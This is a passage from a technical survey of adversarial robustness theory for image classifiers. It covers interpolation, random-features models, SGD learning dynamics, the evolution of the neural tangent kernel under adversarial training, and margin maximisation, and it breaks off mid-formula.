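Interpolation can reduce robustness even when the labels have no noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues proved this for high-dimensional linear models, where interpolating solutions had a higher adversarial risk than regularised ones.

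A simple case shows why. Let the true weights $w^*$ have length 1 and the test inputs be standard Gaussian vectors. Suppose the training inputs are perpendicular, equally long and span half of the squared length of $w^*$. The interpolant is the projection of $w^*$ onto their span, and ridge regression multiplies it by a factor $c$ between 0 and 1. The squared clean error and the squared length of the fitted weights are then

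$$E=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-c)^2,\qquad\|w\|^2=\tfrac12c^2.$$

Shrinking slightly from $c=1$ increases the error only to second order but reduces the size of the weights to first order. The adversarial risk increases with both, so some shrinkage always lowers it. At radius 0.5, the adversarial risk is 0.88 for $c=\tfrac12$ and 1.02 for the interpolant, which is worse than the risk of 1 from predicting zero everywhere.

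Hao and Zhang remark that without noise the interpolant is always robust, in the sense that its risk cannot grow without bound. The noiseless interpolant is a projection of $w^*$, so it is never longer than $w^*$. This is compatible with its risk being higher than it needs to be, which is a stricter standard.

### Network size

The size of the network disappears from the analysis in the infinite-width limit, but random-features models keep it. A random-features model is a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, where the hidden weights $w_j$ stay at their random initial values and only the output weights $a_j$ are trained. Its output $\sum_ja_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ is therefore linear in the trained weights, where $\sigma$ is now the activation function. The attacker perturbs the input $x$ rather than the features directly.

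Hassani and Javanmard (2024) derived exact formulas for the robust error of these models after adversarial training, in the limit where the number of neurons, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. The error depends on the ratio $N/n$ of features to examples. According to Peng and Yang's summary, the error without an attack is lowest when the model has more features than examples, but as the attack gets stronger, such overparameterised models no longer reach the lowest robust error. Hassani and Javanmard call this effect a curse of overparameterisation. Spikes at noisy labels cannot be the cause, because adversarial training does not produce an interpolant in their setting. The formulas assume Gaussian inputs and noise and frozen hidden weights.

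Other theory suggests that larger networks can help. Bubeck and Sellke (2023) proved lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of any network that fits noisy data, and these bounds fall as the number of parameters grows. A smooth fit therefore requires many parameters, but they are not sufficient. Hao and Zhang's interpolants have far more parameters than examples, and their Lipschitz constants still grow without limit.

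Experiments also conflict on how network size affects robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust, while Hao and Zhang cite several studies in which extra capacity reduced robustness. Both findings can be true if larger networks represent robust functions better but also fit noise more easily. The effect of size would then depend on how long training runs and how strongly it is regularised.

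### Learning rate and sampling noise

Gradient flow leaves out the step size and the random choice of examples in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and some explanations of robust overfitting depend on them. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived the exact learning curves of adversarially trained linear and similar models under SGD as the dimension grows. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the prediction error is itself Gaussian. If $e$ is its root-mean-square size and $b=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the average robust loss is

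$$\tfrac12e^2+b\,\epsilon\,e\,\|w\|+\tfrac12\epsilon^2\|w\|^2.$$

The gradient of the adversarial loss is that of ridge regression, with the learning rate multiplied by $1+b\epsilon\|w\|/e$ and a penalty that also depends on $e$ and $\|w\|$. Sabelli proves that the risk under SGD evolves, up to constants, like that of ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and penalty. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression.

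The ridge penalty weakens relative to the learning-rate factor as the fit improves. With $\epsilon=0.1$, their ratio falls from 0.083 at $\|w\|/e=1$ to 0.010 at $\|w\|/e=10$ and 0.0012 at $\|w\|/e=100$. Adversarial training might therefore protect least against overfitting late in training, when protection is needed most. Sabelli's model cannot be used to test this, because it uses each example only once and so cannot overfit a training set.

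The model explains why adversarial training is sensitive to the learning rate. Examples that the weights fit exactly still produce updates, so the updates do not vanish near the solution, whereas in ordinary least squares without noise they do. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, attribute robust overfitting in deep networks to cuts in the learning rate. SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and momentum 0.9 is stable only in directions where the curvature of the loss (an eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives) is below $3.8/\eta$. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 38 to 380, so training can then move into sharper regions of the loss.

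Their bound on the robust test loss contains the curvature multiplied by the variance of the weights. When SGD has settled, this product in a direction with gradient noise $g$ is

$$\frac{10\,\eta\,g}{2-\eta h/1.9}.$$

Cutting the learning rate tenfold immediately reduces it about tenfold, which matches the sudden drop in robust test error after the cut. Over the next 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Xu and Zhang measured a fourfold rise in the largest curvatures and a twofold rise in gradient noise, while robust test error climbed. In clean training, both quantities fell almost to zero after the second cut. Adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against worst-case changes to the weights, kept both lower and reduced robust overfitting.

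By their formula, curvature has little effect unless it is close to the stability limit. If it stays below half the limit, the denominator lies between 1 and 2, so a fourfold rise in curvature less than doubles the product. Even with the doubled noise, the product grows less than fourfold, too little to undo the tenfold drop. The measurements also cover only the 20 sharpest directions and omit some terms of the bound. Curvature and robust test error rise together in these measurements, but that does not show that one causes the other.

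Robustness can fall late in training without a learning-rate cut. The exact kernel solutions of Hou and colleagues have no learning rate or sampling noise, yet their adversarial risk still rises late in training, although the cause there is label noise in clean training. A fixed kernel does not easily explain the rise in curvature. With the squared loss and clean inputs, the non-zero curvatures of the linearised network are the eigenvalues of $K(X,X)$, which stay constant. Perturbed inputs and a classification loss can change these curvatures somewhat, but a fourfold rise suggests that the tangent kernel itself changes.

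## How the tangent kernel changes in adversarially trained networks

The tangent kernel changes a great deal during adversarial training of ordinary networks. Most of the change happens in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), after which the kernel barely changes for a long stretch. A fixed kernel could therefore still describe the later part of training, if it is the learned kernel rather than the initial one. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 are relevant to this idea. The accuracies they report are out of date and matter mainly in comparison with one another.

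### Measuring the kernel of a finite network

To compute a finite network's tangent kernel at a given point in training, researchers take the gradient of each output with respect to all the parameters, for each image in a set, and then the inner product of every pair of gradients. With 10 classes, 500 images give 5,000 gradients and a matrix of 25 million entries. The whole CIFAR-10 training set would give 250 billion entries, so studies use a few hundred images. Researchers usually keep only the blocks that pair a class with itself and average them into one matrix with a row and a column for each image.

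The kernel distance between two such matrices is

$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices, treated as long vectors. The kernel matrix of the earlier two-point example is 0.106 away from the identity matrix. The distance is zero whenever one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it registers rotation but not growth. The distance between consecutive epochs is the kernel velocity.

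The effective rank measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$. It ranges from 1, when one eigenvalue dominates, to $n$, when all are equal. The two-point example, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, has an effective rank of 1.75.

Kernel specialisation measures how well each class's kernel block aligns with that class's labels, relative to the other blocks. Let $y_c$ be the vector with a 1 for each image of class $c$ and 0 for the rest. The matrix $y_cy_c^\top$ then has a 1 for each pair of images in class $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The specialisation of class $c$ is the cosine between its kernel block and this matrix, divided by the average cosine between this matrix and the blocks of all the classes. A value of 1 means that the block for class $c$ aligns with the class's labels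 no better than the average block does.

### Attacks computed from the initial kernel

If a network stays in the kernel regime, its initial kernel should predict where it is vulnerable. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this by differentiating the closed formula for clean training with respect to the input. For labels $y=\pm1$, the best single step is

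$$x'=x-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla f_t(x).$$

Computing it takes the architecture and the training data, but not the trained weights.

One-hidden-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons were trained on clean images, using the squared loss and a small learning rate. The tasks were telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10 and classifying handwritten digits. The tangent kernel's loss gradients were closely aligned with the networks' own throughout training. On cars and planes, an attack based on the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as an attack on the network itself, eventually to 0%.

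### Robust features as eigenvectors

The kernel also offers a way to say what a "feature" is. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) had proposed that adversarial examples exist because images contain patterns that predict the label but that tiny perturbations can erase. Tsilivis and Kempe split the clean solution into one function for each eigenvector $u_i$ of $K(X,X)$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

$$f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,K(x,X)\,u_iu_i^\top y.$$

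These features add up to the minimum-norm interpolant. In the two-point example, the shared pattern gives the feature $\tfrac13\big(K(x,x_1)+K(x,x_2)\big)$ and the difference pattern gives $K(x,x_1)-K(x,x_2)$. An attack that changes the sum of the two kernel values by 0.1 moves the first feature by 0.033, while one that changes their difference by 0.1 moves the second by 0.1. The second feature moves more because it is divided by a smaller eigenvalue.

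Tsilivis and Kempe took the first 100 features of several fully connected and convolutional kernels, used each feature alone as a classifier, and measured its accuracy on held-out images with and without a one-step attack against that feature. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to stay accurate under attack, while many others predicted well on clean images but failed under attack. The top features looked alike across architectures. For a picture of a car, the fourth seemed to follow the dominant colour and the fifth the horizontal edges. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) gives a proof that the top features are more robust.

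Gradient flow fits patterns with large eigenvalues first, so a cleanly trained network in the kernel regime learns its robust features early and its fragile ones later. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' result that clean training can be optimally robust if it is stopped early.

Tsilivis and Kempe tried to build a robust classifier by ranking the features by robustness and keeping only the best few. For cars and planes, this gave some robustness, and there was a best number of features to keep. For the ten digits, they could not reach useful accuracy without losing robustness. They concluded that the robust features of cleanly trained models are unlikely to be enough, and that some data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary, at least for the models they tested.

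### The kernel under adversarial training

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tracked the kernel of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measuring it on 500 training images. They trained for 100 epochs on clean images, on adversarial images, or on clean images for 50 epochs and then adversarial ones for 50. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, with a check at 8/255.

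In both clean and adversarial training, the tangent kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. Switching from clean to adversarial training at epoch 50 caused only a small burst of change, so the clean kernel was probably closer to the adversarial one than the initial kernel was. At the larger perturbation radius, the two final kernels were slightly further apart and the adversarial one took longer to settle.

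The adversarial kernel had lower specialisation, which Loo and colleagues take as a sign that classes share more of their features. They also searched for images whose parameter gradients best matched each kernel's top eigenvectors. The images looked like noise for the initial kernel, showed hints of edges for the kernel from clean training, and clearly belonged to particular classes for the adversarial kernel.

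Tsilivis and Kempe ran a similar comparison with smaller convolutional networks, a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 200 epochs at a constant learning rate. Under adversarial training, the kernel rotated further and faster than under clean training. It stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs, whereas the clean kernel kept growing until late in training. On handwritten digits, the largest kernel values were roughly 120 at the start, 10,000 after adversarial training and 150,000 after clean training. They conclude that adversarial training enters the lazy regime much earlier than clean training. That conclusion is partly about the kernel's size, which the kernel distance ignores, and this may be why Loo and colleagues' curves show a smaller difference.

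Loo and colleagues found that the adversarial kernel had a higher effective rank, meaning its eigenvalues were more evenly spread. Tsilivis and Kempe found that its top 20 eigenvalues made up a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues, which they interpreted as more weight on robust features. These findings can both be true, because squaring gives more weight to the few largest eigenvalues, while the effective rank also reflects the many small ones. The networks also differed between the two papers.

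### Training on a frozen kernel

To find out what the learned kernel contributes, Loo and colleagues trained a network for some number of epochs, froze its kernel, and trained for another 100 epochs on top. Freezing means replacing the network with its linearisation around the current weights $\theta_t$:

$$f_\theta(x)=f_{\theta_t}(x)+(\theta-\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x).$$

The first term is the function the network has already learned in the first stage. The "centred" version drops this term, so the second stage starts from zero and the first stage affects it only through the kernel. The running averages that batch normalisation uses to rescale activations were also frozen, since changing them would change the kernel.

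The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255 for centred training, averaged over three runs. For comparison, 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training gave 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy.

| Frozen kernel | Clean second stage: clean / robust | Adversarial second stage: clean / robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At initialisation | 34.11 / 0.00 | 10.46 / 6.27 |
| After 100 epochs of clean training | 85.06 / 41.41 | 84.85 / 76.15 |
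| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65 / 55.46 | 81.23 / 57.50 |

A second stage of training that used the kernel from adversarial training produced a robust classifier even without adversarial examples. The kernel from clean training also gave a fairly robust classifier, even though the cleanly trained network itself had no robust accuracy. Results with that kernel varied by almost ten points between runs.

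The integral formula for the learned function explains how a network can be less robust than its own kernel. The function is the sum of contributions from the kernel at each moment in training, weighted by the errors at that moment. By about epoch 30 the network had nearly fitted its training set, so the errors were small and the later, more robust kernels contributed little. Centred training starts the function again from zero, so all of it comes from the late kernel.

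The most striking figure, 76.15%, came from adversarial training on the frozen clean kernel. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that learning the features first and fitting them robustly afterwards may be easier than doing both at once. There are two reasons to be careful with this number. They tested only with a PGD attack, which they acknowledge nobody has shown to be reliable against linearised or centred networks. Their ordinary adversarial training was also weak. It got 51.77% at a radius of 4/255, while Rice and colleagues' networks reached 56.8% at 8/255, a larger radius that can only lower accuracy. At 8/255, centred training on the adversarial kernel got 49.15% against a baseline of 35.80%, but that 49.15% is about what Rice and colleagues' networks still had at the end of training.

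Tsilivis and Kempe linearised their CIFAR-10 network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training, then continued adversarial training on the linearised network. Training stagnated compared with the full network, though it did not collapse. The earlier they linearised, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. This agrees with the small gain in the last row of the table, from 55.46% to 57.50%. Neither experiment covers the surprising case of a kernel from clean training.

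### Small kernel changes with large effects

Loo and colleagues also compared a frozen kernel with one that could still move. They trained adversarially for 10 epochs and then trained on clean images in different ways, with the batch-normalisation averages frozen and the earlier output subtracted:

| Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Kernel distance moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
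| None (network after 10 epochs) | 78.33 | 48.73 | – |
| Frozen kernel | 81.73 | 62.09 | 0 |
| Ordinary SGD, learning rate 0.0001 | 82.11 | 44.99 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 82.21 | 44.39 | 0.029 |

Clean training on the frozen kernel raised robust accuracy by 13 points. With ordinary SGD at the smaller learning rate, the kernel moved a distance of only 0.014 (an angle of about 10 degrees). Robust accuracy ended 17 points lower than with the frozen kernel, while clean accuracy was almost the same.

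A small kernel distance is weak evidence that a fixed kernel describes training, because the distance depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. The formula for the fitted function divides by the eigenvalues, so the function depends heavily on the small ones. Suppose two kernel matrices share their eigenvectors, and one has eigenvalues 100 and 1 while the other has 100 and 0.1. Their distance is about 0.00004, but training with the second kernel fits the pattern with the smaller eigenvalue ten times more slowly. The measured kernel velocity could therefore fall to nearly zero while the kernel is still changing in ways that matter for robustness.

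### A second phase after the learning rate falls

*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet-18 over 200 epochs of training, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. It compared clean training with several adversarial methods at radius 8/255 and measured the kernel on both clean images and their perturbed copies. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, then stayed nearly still until epoch 100. After the first cut it changed sharply again and kept changing until the end of training.

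According to the paper, earlier studies missed this second phase because they looked only at the early part of training. That fits the study by Loo and colleagues, which stopped at 100 epochs. But Tsilivis and Kempe trained for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, and their adversarial kernel stayed settled. This suggests that the second phase comes from the learning rate cut, not from longer training.

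Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting begins soon after the first learning-rate cut, so it happens while the kernel is changing. Xu and Zhang also saw the curvature of the loss rise after a cut. An explanation of robust overfitting that assumes a fixed kernel therefore leaves out a change that happens at the same time. Still, the change in the kernel cannot be the whole cause, because the kernel also changes after the cut in clean training, where test error usually keeps falling.

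The longer runs also weaken the case for effective rank as a sign of robustness. Up to epoch 100, the robust networks had the higher effective rank, as Loo and colleagues had reported. After the cut, clean training, PGD training and single-step adversarial training all reached similar values, while temporal ensembling (TE), a variant that avoids robust overfitting, had a lower one. Specialisation was a better indicator when measured on perturbed images, where a value near 1 went with higher robust accuracy.

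The two ResNet-18 studies differ more sharply on the early kernels. *Rethinking Adversarial Training* found that all the training methods reached nearly the same kernel in the first phase and separated only in the second. If so, the early epochs do not need adversarial examples, which take a lot of computation. The paper tests this by training on clean images first and then switching to TE. Accuracies are for CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of several attacks.

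| Clean epochs first | Training time (seconds) | Clean accuracy | Robust, PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.93 | 55.17 | 50.50 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 81.23 | 54.16 | 49.02 |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.43 | 52.82 | 47.20 |
| 160 | 7,600 | 78.27 | 49.60 | 43.22 |

Training for 140 clean epochs and then 60 adversarial ones lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points and halved the training time. The loss is real but small for the time saved. This result supports the idea that the early kernels are interchangeable, at least as starting points for further training in which the kernel can still change. They are not interchangeable once frozen, since Loo and colleagues got 62.09% robust accuracy from a kernel frozen after 10 adversarial epochs but little from kernels frozen early in clean training.

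### Initial and learned kernels

These experiments are good evidence that the initial kernel does not describe adversarially trained networks of ordinary size. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed from it did not transfer at all to fully trained ResNets, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel attacks worked on wide, shallow networks with small learning rates. The failure of centred training on the initial kernel is weaker evidence, because this ResNet's initial kernel was poor and better fixed kernels exist. Centred training reached only 34% clean accuracy, while Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network that reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10, and Fu and Wang's fixed-kernel Adv-NTK reached about 31% robust accuracy at the same radius.

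The evidence for the learned kernel is more conditional. Freezing the kernel keeps most of the clean accuracy and can add robustness. But a network trained on a frozen kernel is a different classifier from one that continues to train normally, and the 17-point gap above shows how much the two can differ. With a standard schedule, a kernel taken at epoch 50 is also a poor guide to the network at epoch 200.

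*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cites Wang and colleagues' impossibility theorem as a reason why theory must move beyond the lazy regime. The theorem covers networks whose weights stay close to their random initialization. It does not apply to training on a frozen learned kernel, which is also lazy, but around weights that have already been trained.

All of the measurements in ordinary networks used images at most 32 pixels wide and networks of moderate size. The kernel matrices cover at most 500 training images, or 1% of CIFAR-10. None of the three papers varied the width of an adversarially trained network, so they don't show whether the kernel would change less in a wider one. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that, in clean training on a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks, the effect of width depends on how the network's weights and learning rates scale with it, and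 that longer training and larger learning rates change the kernel more. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) notes that the theorems on a fixed kernel at infinite width concern regression, whereas practitioners train image classifiers on classification losses.

The learned kernel also depends on how the weights are initialized. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, networks initialized with Gaussian and with uniform random weights followed similar courses and reached similar accuracy, but ended at different kernels. A theory built on the learned kernel would first have to predict that kernel, whereas the infinite-width kernel is known in advance.

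A kernel does not always become more robust as it adapts to the data. In 2026, Yadav and colleagues tested recursive feature machines, kernel methods that repeatedly fit the data and then stretch the input space along the directions in which the fitted function is steepest. The machines kept nearly all the robustness of their starting kernel, but extra rounds of feature learning could reduce it. The study used Gaussian and Laplacian kernels rather than tangent kernels, and the training was clean. In Loo and colleagues' networks, by contrast, clean training made the tangent kernel steadily more robust.

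## Margins: the limit of adversarial training on classification losses

The theorems about fixed kernels have mostly used the squared loss, but practitioners train classifiers on the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. For a label $y=\pm1$, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. The squared loss reaches its minimum when the output equals the label, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as $yf(x)$ grows and never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss on all of them, so no finite weights minimise it.

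The weights grow slowly. When $yf(x)$ is large, the logistic loss is nearly $e^{-yf(x)}$, and most proofs use this exponential loss. With a single example $x=y=1$, gradient flow on this loss from zero gives $w_t=\ln(1+t)$, which is 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million. A classifier uses only the sign of its output, which does not depend on the length of $w$, so what matters is the direction the weights converge to.

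### The robust margin

The margin of a linear classifier is the Euclidean distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training point. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that clean gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin, also known as the support vector machine.

Under attack, the worst perturbation lowers $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm from the earlier linear model. The robust margin is

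$$\gamma_\epsilon(w)=\frac{\min_i m_i(w)}{\|w\|_2},\qquad m_i(w)=y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\epsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The robust margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point of any perturbation ball. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training converges in direction to the classifier $u$ with the largest robust margin if some linear classifier separates the perturbed data. Their proof covers gradient descent with small steps. For gradient flow on the exponential loss $L(w)=\sum_i e^{-m_i(w)}$, a shorter argument works. Let $u$ have length 1 and robust margin $\gamma>0$.

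1. The negative gradient of $L$ is $\sum_i e^{-m_i}y_ix_i'$, where $x_i'$ is the worst perturbed copy of $x_i$. Since $y_i\,u\cdot x_i'\ge\gamma$ everywhere in the ball, the component of this vector along $u$ is at least $\gamma L$. Hence $\|\nabla L\|\ge\gamma L$.
2. The quantity $-\log L$ therefore rises at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2/L\ge\gamma\|\nabla L\|$, while $\|w_t\|$ grows no faster than $\|\nabla L\|$. With $n$ examples and a zero start, $-\log L(w_t)\ge\gamma\|w_t\|-\log n$.
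3. The loss is at least $e^{-\min_i m_i}$, so $\min_i m_i(w_t)\ge-\log L(w_t)$. Dividing by $\|w_t\|$ gives

$$\gamma_\epsilon(w_t)\ge\gamma-\frac{\log n}{\|w_t\|}.$$

Step 1 also implies that the loss falls at a rate of at least $\gamma^2L^2$, so the loss tends to zero and $\|w_t\|$ tends to infinity. The robust margin then converges to its largest possible value. Only one direction attains that value, so the direction of the weights converges to it.

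Take the inputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both labeled $+1$, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. If the attack radius is at most $\tfrac14$, the direction of largest robust margin points from the origin to the nearest corner of the perturbation boxes.

| Training radius | Limiting direction | Largest $\ell_\infty$ attack the classifier withstands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.417 |
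| 0.1 | (0.94, 0.35) | 0.432 |
| 0.2 | (0.99, 0.16) | 0.464 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

For an $\ell_2$ attack, the dual norm is $\|w\|_2$, so the robust margin is the ordinary margin minus $\epsilon$. This reduction is the same for every classifier, so adversarial training converges to the same classifier as clean training. If the radius exceeds the largest margin in the attack's norm, no linear classifier separates the perturbed data, and the robust loss has a finite minimiser. Li and colleagues show that this minimiser also solves clean training with a penalty on $\|w\|_*$.

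### The same problem in the kernel regime

Li and colleagues left open whether their result extends to very wide networks. With a fixed kernel and an exact attack, the argument above extends directly. Replace $w$ by the function $f$, each perturbed input by $K(\cdot,x_i')$, and $m_i$ by the smallest value of $y_if$ on the ball around $x_i$. The three steps use only inner products, so they hold in any RKHS. The flow converges in direction to the solution of

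$$\min_f\|f\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i+\delta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon.$$

This problem has a solution whenever some function in the RKHS classifies every perturbed copy correctly by a positive amount. For the ReLU tangent kernel, such a function exists if balls with different labels do not overlap. The same holds for the Gaussian kernel, even though no function in its RKHS can reach zero squared loss across a ball. A classifier only needs the correct sign throughout each ball, not a constant value, so the constraints do not force it to be flat at the training points. That flatness was the source of the steep slopes in Zhang and Li's analysis.

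### How slowly the direction converges

With a fixed radius, the error in the direction shrinks only logarithmically. Feng and Paudice (2026) prove a rate of $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on linear models in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, and show it is tight for the two inputs in the table at radius $\tfrac14$. This expression equals 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Their theorem allows any constant step size, whereas Li and colleagues needed a step size exponentially small in $\sqrt d$.

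The robust loss has no convergence rate that holds for every separable dataset. For any number of steps $T$ that is large enough relative to the attack radius, Feng and Paudice construct a separable dataset with a single example on which the robust loss after $T$ steps is still above a constant, whatever the step size. The example has one large coordinate and about $16T^4$ coordinates smaller than the attack radius. The weights on the small coordinates keep jumping across zero, and their combined effect cancels the progress on the large coordinate. For 100 steps, the example needs about 1.6 billion coordinates, so this is a worst case rather than a typical one. On the same data, the loss also rises infinitely often, which cannot happen in clean logistic regression.

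An $\ell_2$ attack can speed up convergence if the radius is just below the margin. For the single example $x=y=1$,

$$w_t=\frac{\ln\big(1+(1-\epsilon)^2t\big)}{1-\epsilon}.$$

After a million units of time, this is 13.8 for clean training and about 460 for $\epsilon=0.99$. Li and colleagues prove that if the radius is chosen to suit the number of steps $T$, the error in direction falls roughly like $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/\log T$. Choosing that radius requires knowing the margin in advance. In their experiments on the handwritten digits 2 and 9, adversarial training also lowered the clean training loss of one-hidden-layer networks faster than clean training did, but the gap shrank as the networks got wider.

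### Deep homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its parameters by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and $L$ is the number of trained layers. Residual connections usually break it. The normalised margin of a homogeneous network is $\min_iy_if_\theta(x_i)/\|\theta\|^L$, and maximising it is equivalent to solving

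$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the clean training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin keeps rising under gradient flow. Any limiting direction of the parameters is then a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem. At a KKT point, no small change to the parameters shortens $\theta$ to first order while still satisfying the constraints.

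Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to adversarial training. They prove that the limit is a KKT point of a margin problem with adversarial examples in place of clean inputs. The result covers $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations from PGD and from two single-step attacks. Homogeneity helps because rescaling the parameters changes only the length of the input gradient. These attacks use only the gradient's direction or signs, so the perturbation depends on the direction of $\theta$ and not on its size. The margin constraints apply only to the adversarial examples that the attack finds. For deep linear networks on separable data, they prove convergence to the largest-margin classifier of the original data, as in the linear model under $\ell_2$ attacks.

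A KKT point need not be the best solution (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). Every KKT point is optimal in the linear and kernel problems because they are convex, but the network problem is not convex. For example, suppose we train both layers of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on two unit inputs 100° apart, both with label $+1$. One solution gives each input its own neuron, pointing at it, and has $\|\theta\|^2=4$. Each neuron is inactive at the other input, so no small change improves the network. A single neuron halfway between the inputs also meets both constraints, with $\|\theta\|^2=3.11$. Gradient flow can converge to the first solution even though the second has a larger margin.

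*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the theorem for clean training to a class of non-homogeneous networks. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends it to other training algorithms, each with its own margin. Even when gradient descent would eventually converge to the most robust boundary, it can fail to reach it in any practical time, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026).

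### Clean training and averaged features

The margin in these theorems compares the output with the size of the parameters, and it can be large even when inputs lie close to the decision boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi et al., 2022) proves that clean gradient flow on nearly perpendicular inputs can end at a fragile two-layer ReLU network even when a much more robust one exists. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) extends this to clusters of inputs with nearly perpendicular centres. The trained network classifies new clean inputs well but misclassifies them after small perturbations. The theorem covers every KKT point, so a better optimiser for the margin problem would not help.

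*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) uses a data model that makes the cause easy to see. The data come from $K$ equally likely clusters whose centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each input is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise of total length about $\alpha$. The first $K_1$ clusters have label $+1$ and the others have label $-1$, and the network sees only these two labels.

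A network can classify the data with one neuron direction per class, along the average of that class's centres. Without noise, its output at a centre is $\pm1$. An attacker can move the input along all $K$ centres at once, which pushes the output toward the opposite sign at a rate of $\sqrt K$ per unit of length. A perturbation of length $1/\sqrt K$ therefore changes the prediction. With 100 clusters, this length is 0.1, although the centres are 1.41 apart.

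The averaged network has the larger margin because it needs smaller weights to produce the same output. Its neuron for the positive class has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K_1}$ with each centre, so the product of its input and output weights must be $\sqrt{K_1}$. A network with one neuron for each centre needs a product of 1 for each of its $K_1$ neurons, which adds up to $K_1$. With 50 positive clusters, the total is 7.1 for the averaged network and 50 for the other.

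Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that gradient descent from small initial weights finds such averages in two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights. In their scaling, where the $k$ centres have length $\sqrt d$, the trained network is vulnerable to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, while other two-layer networks withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Their analysis covers a finite training time, so it does not rely on the slow convergence to a KKT point. They also prove that, without adversarial examples, a network trained on cluster labels instead of class labels learns the individual centres, and the binary classifier built from it is robust to perturbations up to order $\sqrt d$. Their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 support these results.

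Adversarial training rules out the averaged solution in a different way. When the perturbation radius exceeds $1/\sqrt K$, this solution violates the constraints of the adversarial margin problem, so a network that fits its adversarial examples cannot converge to it. At smaller radii, the constraints still allow it.

### Robustness from a different activation

Min and Vidal change the activation function and keep clean training. Their neurons compute

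$$v\,\frac{\max(w\cdot x,0)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

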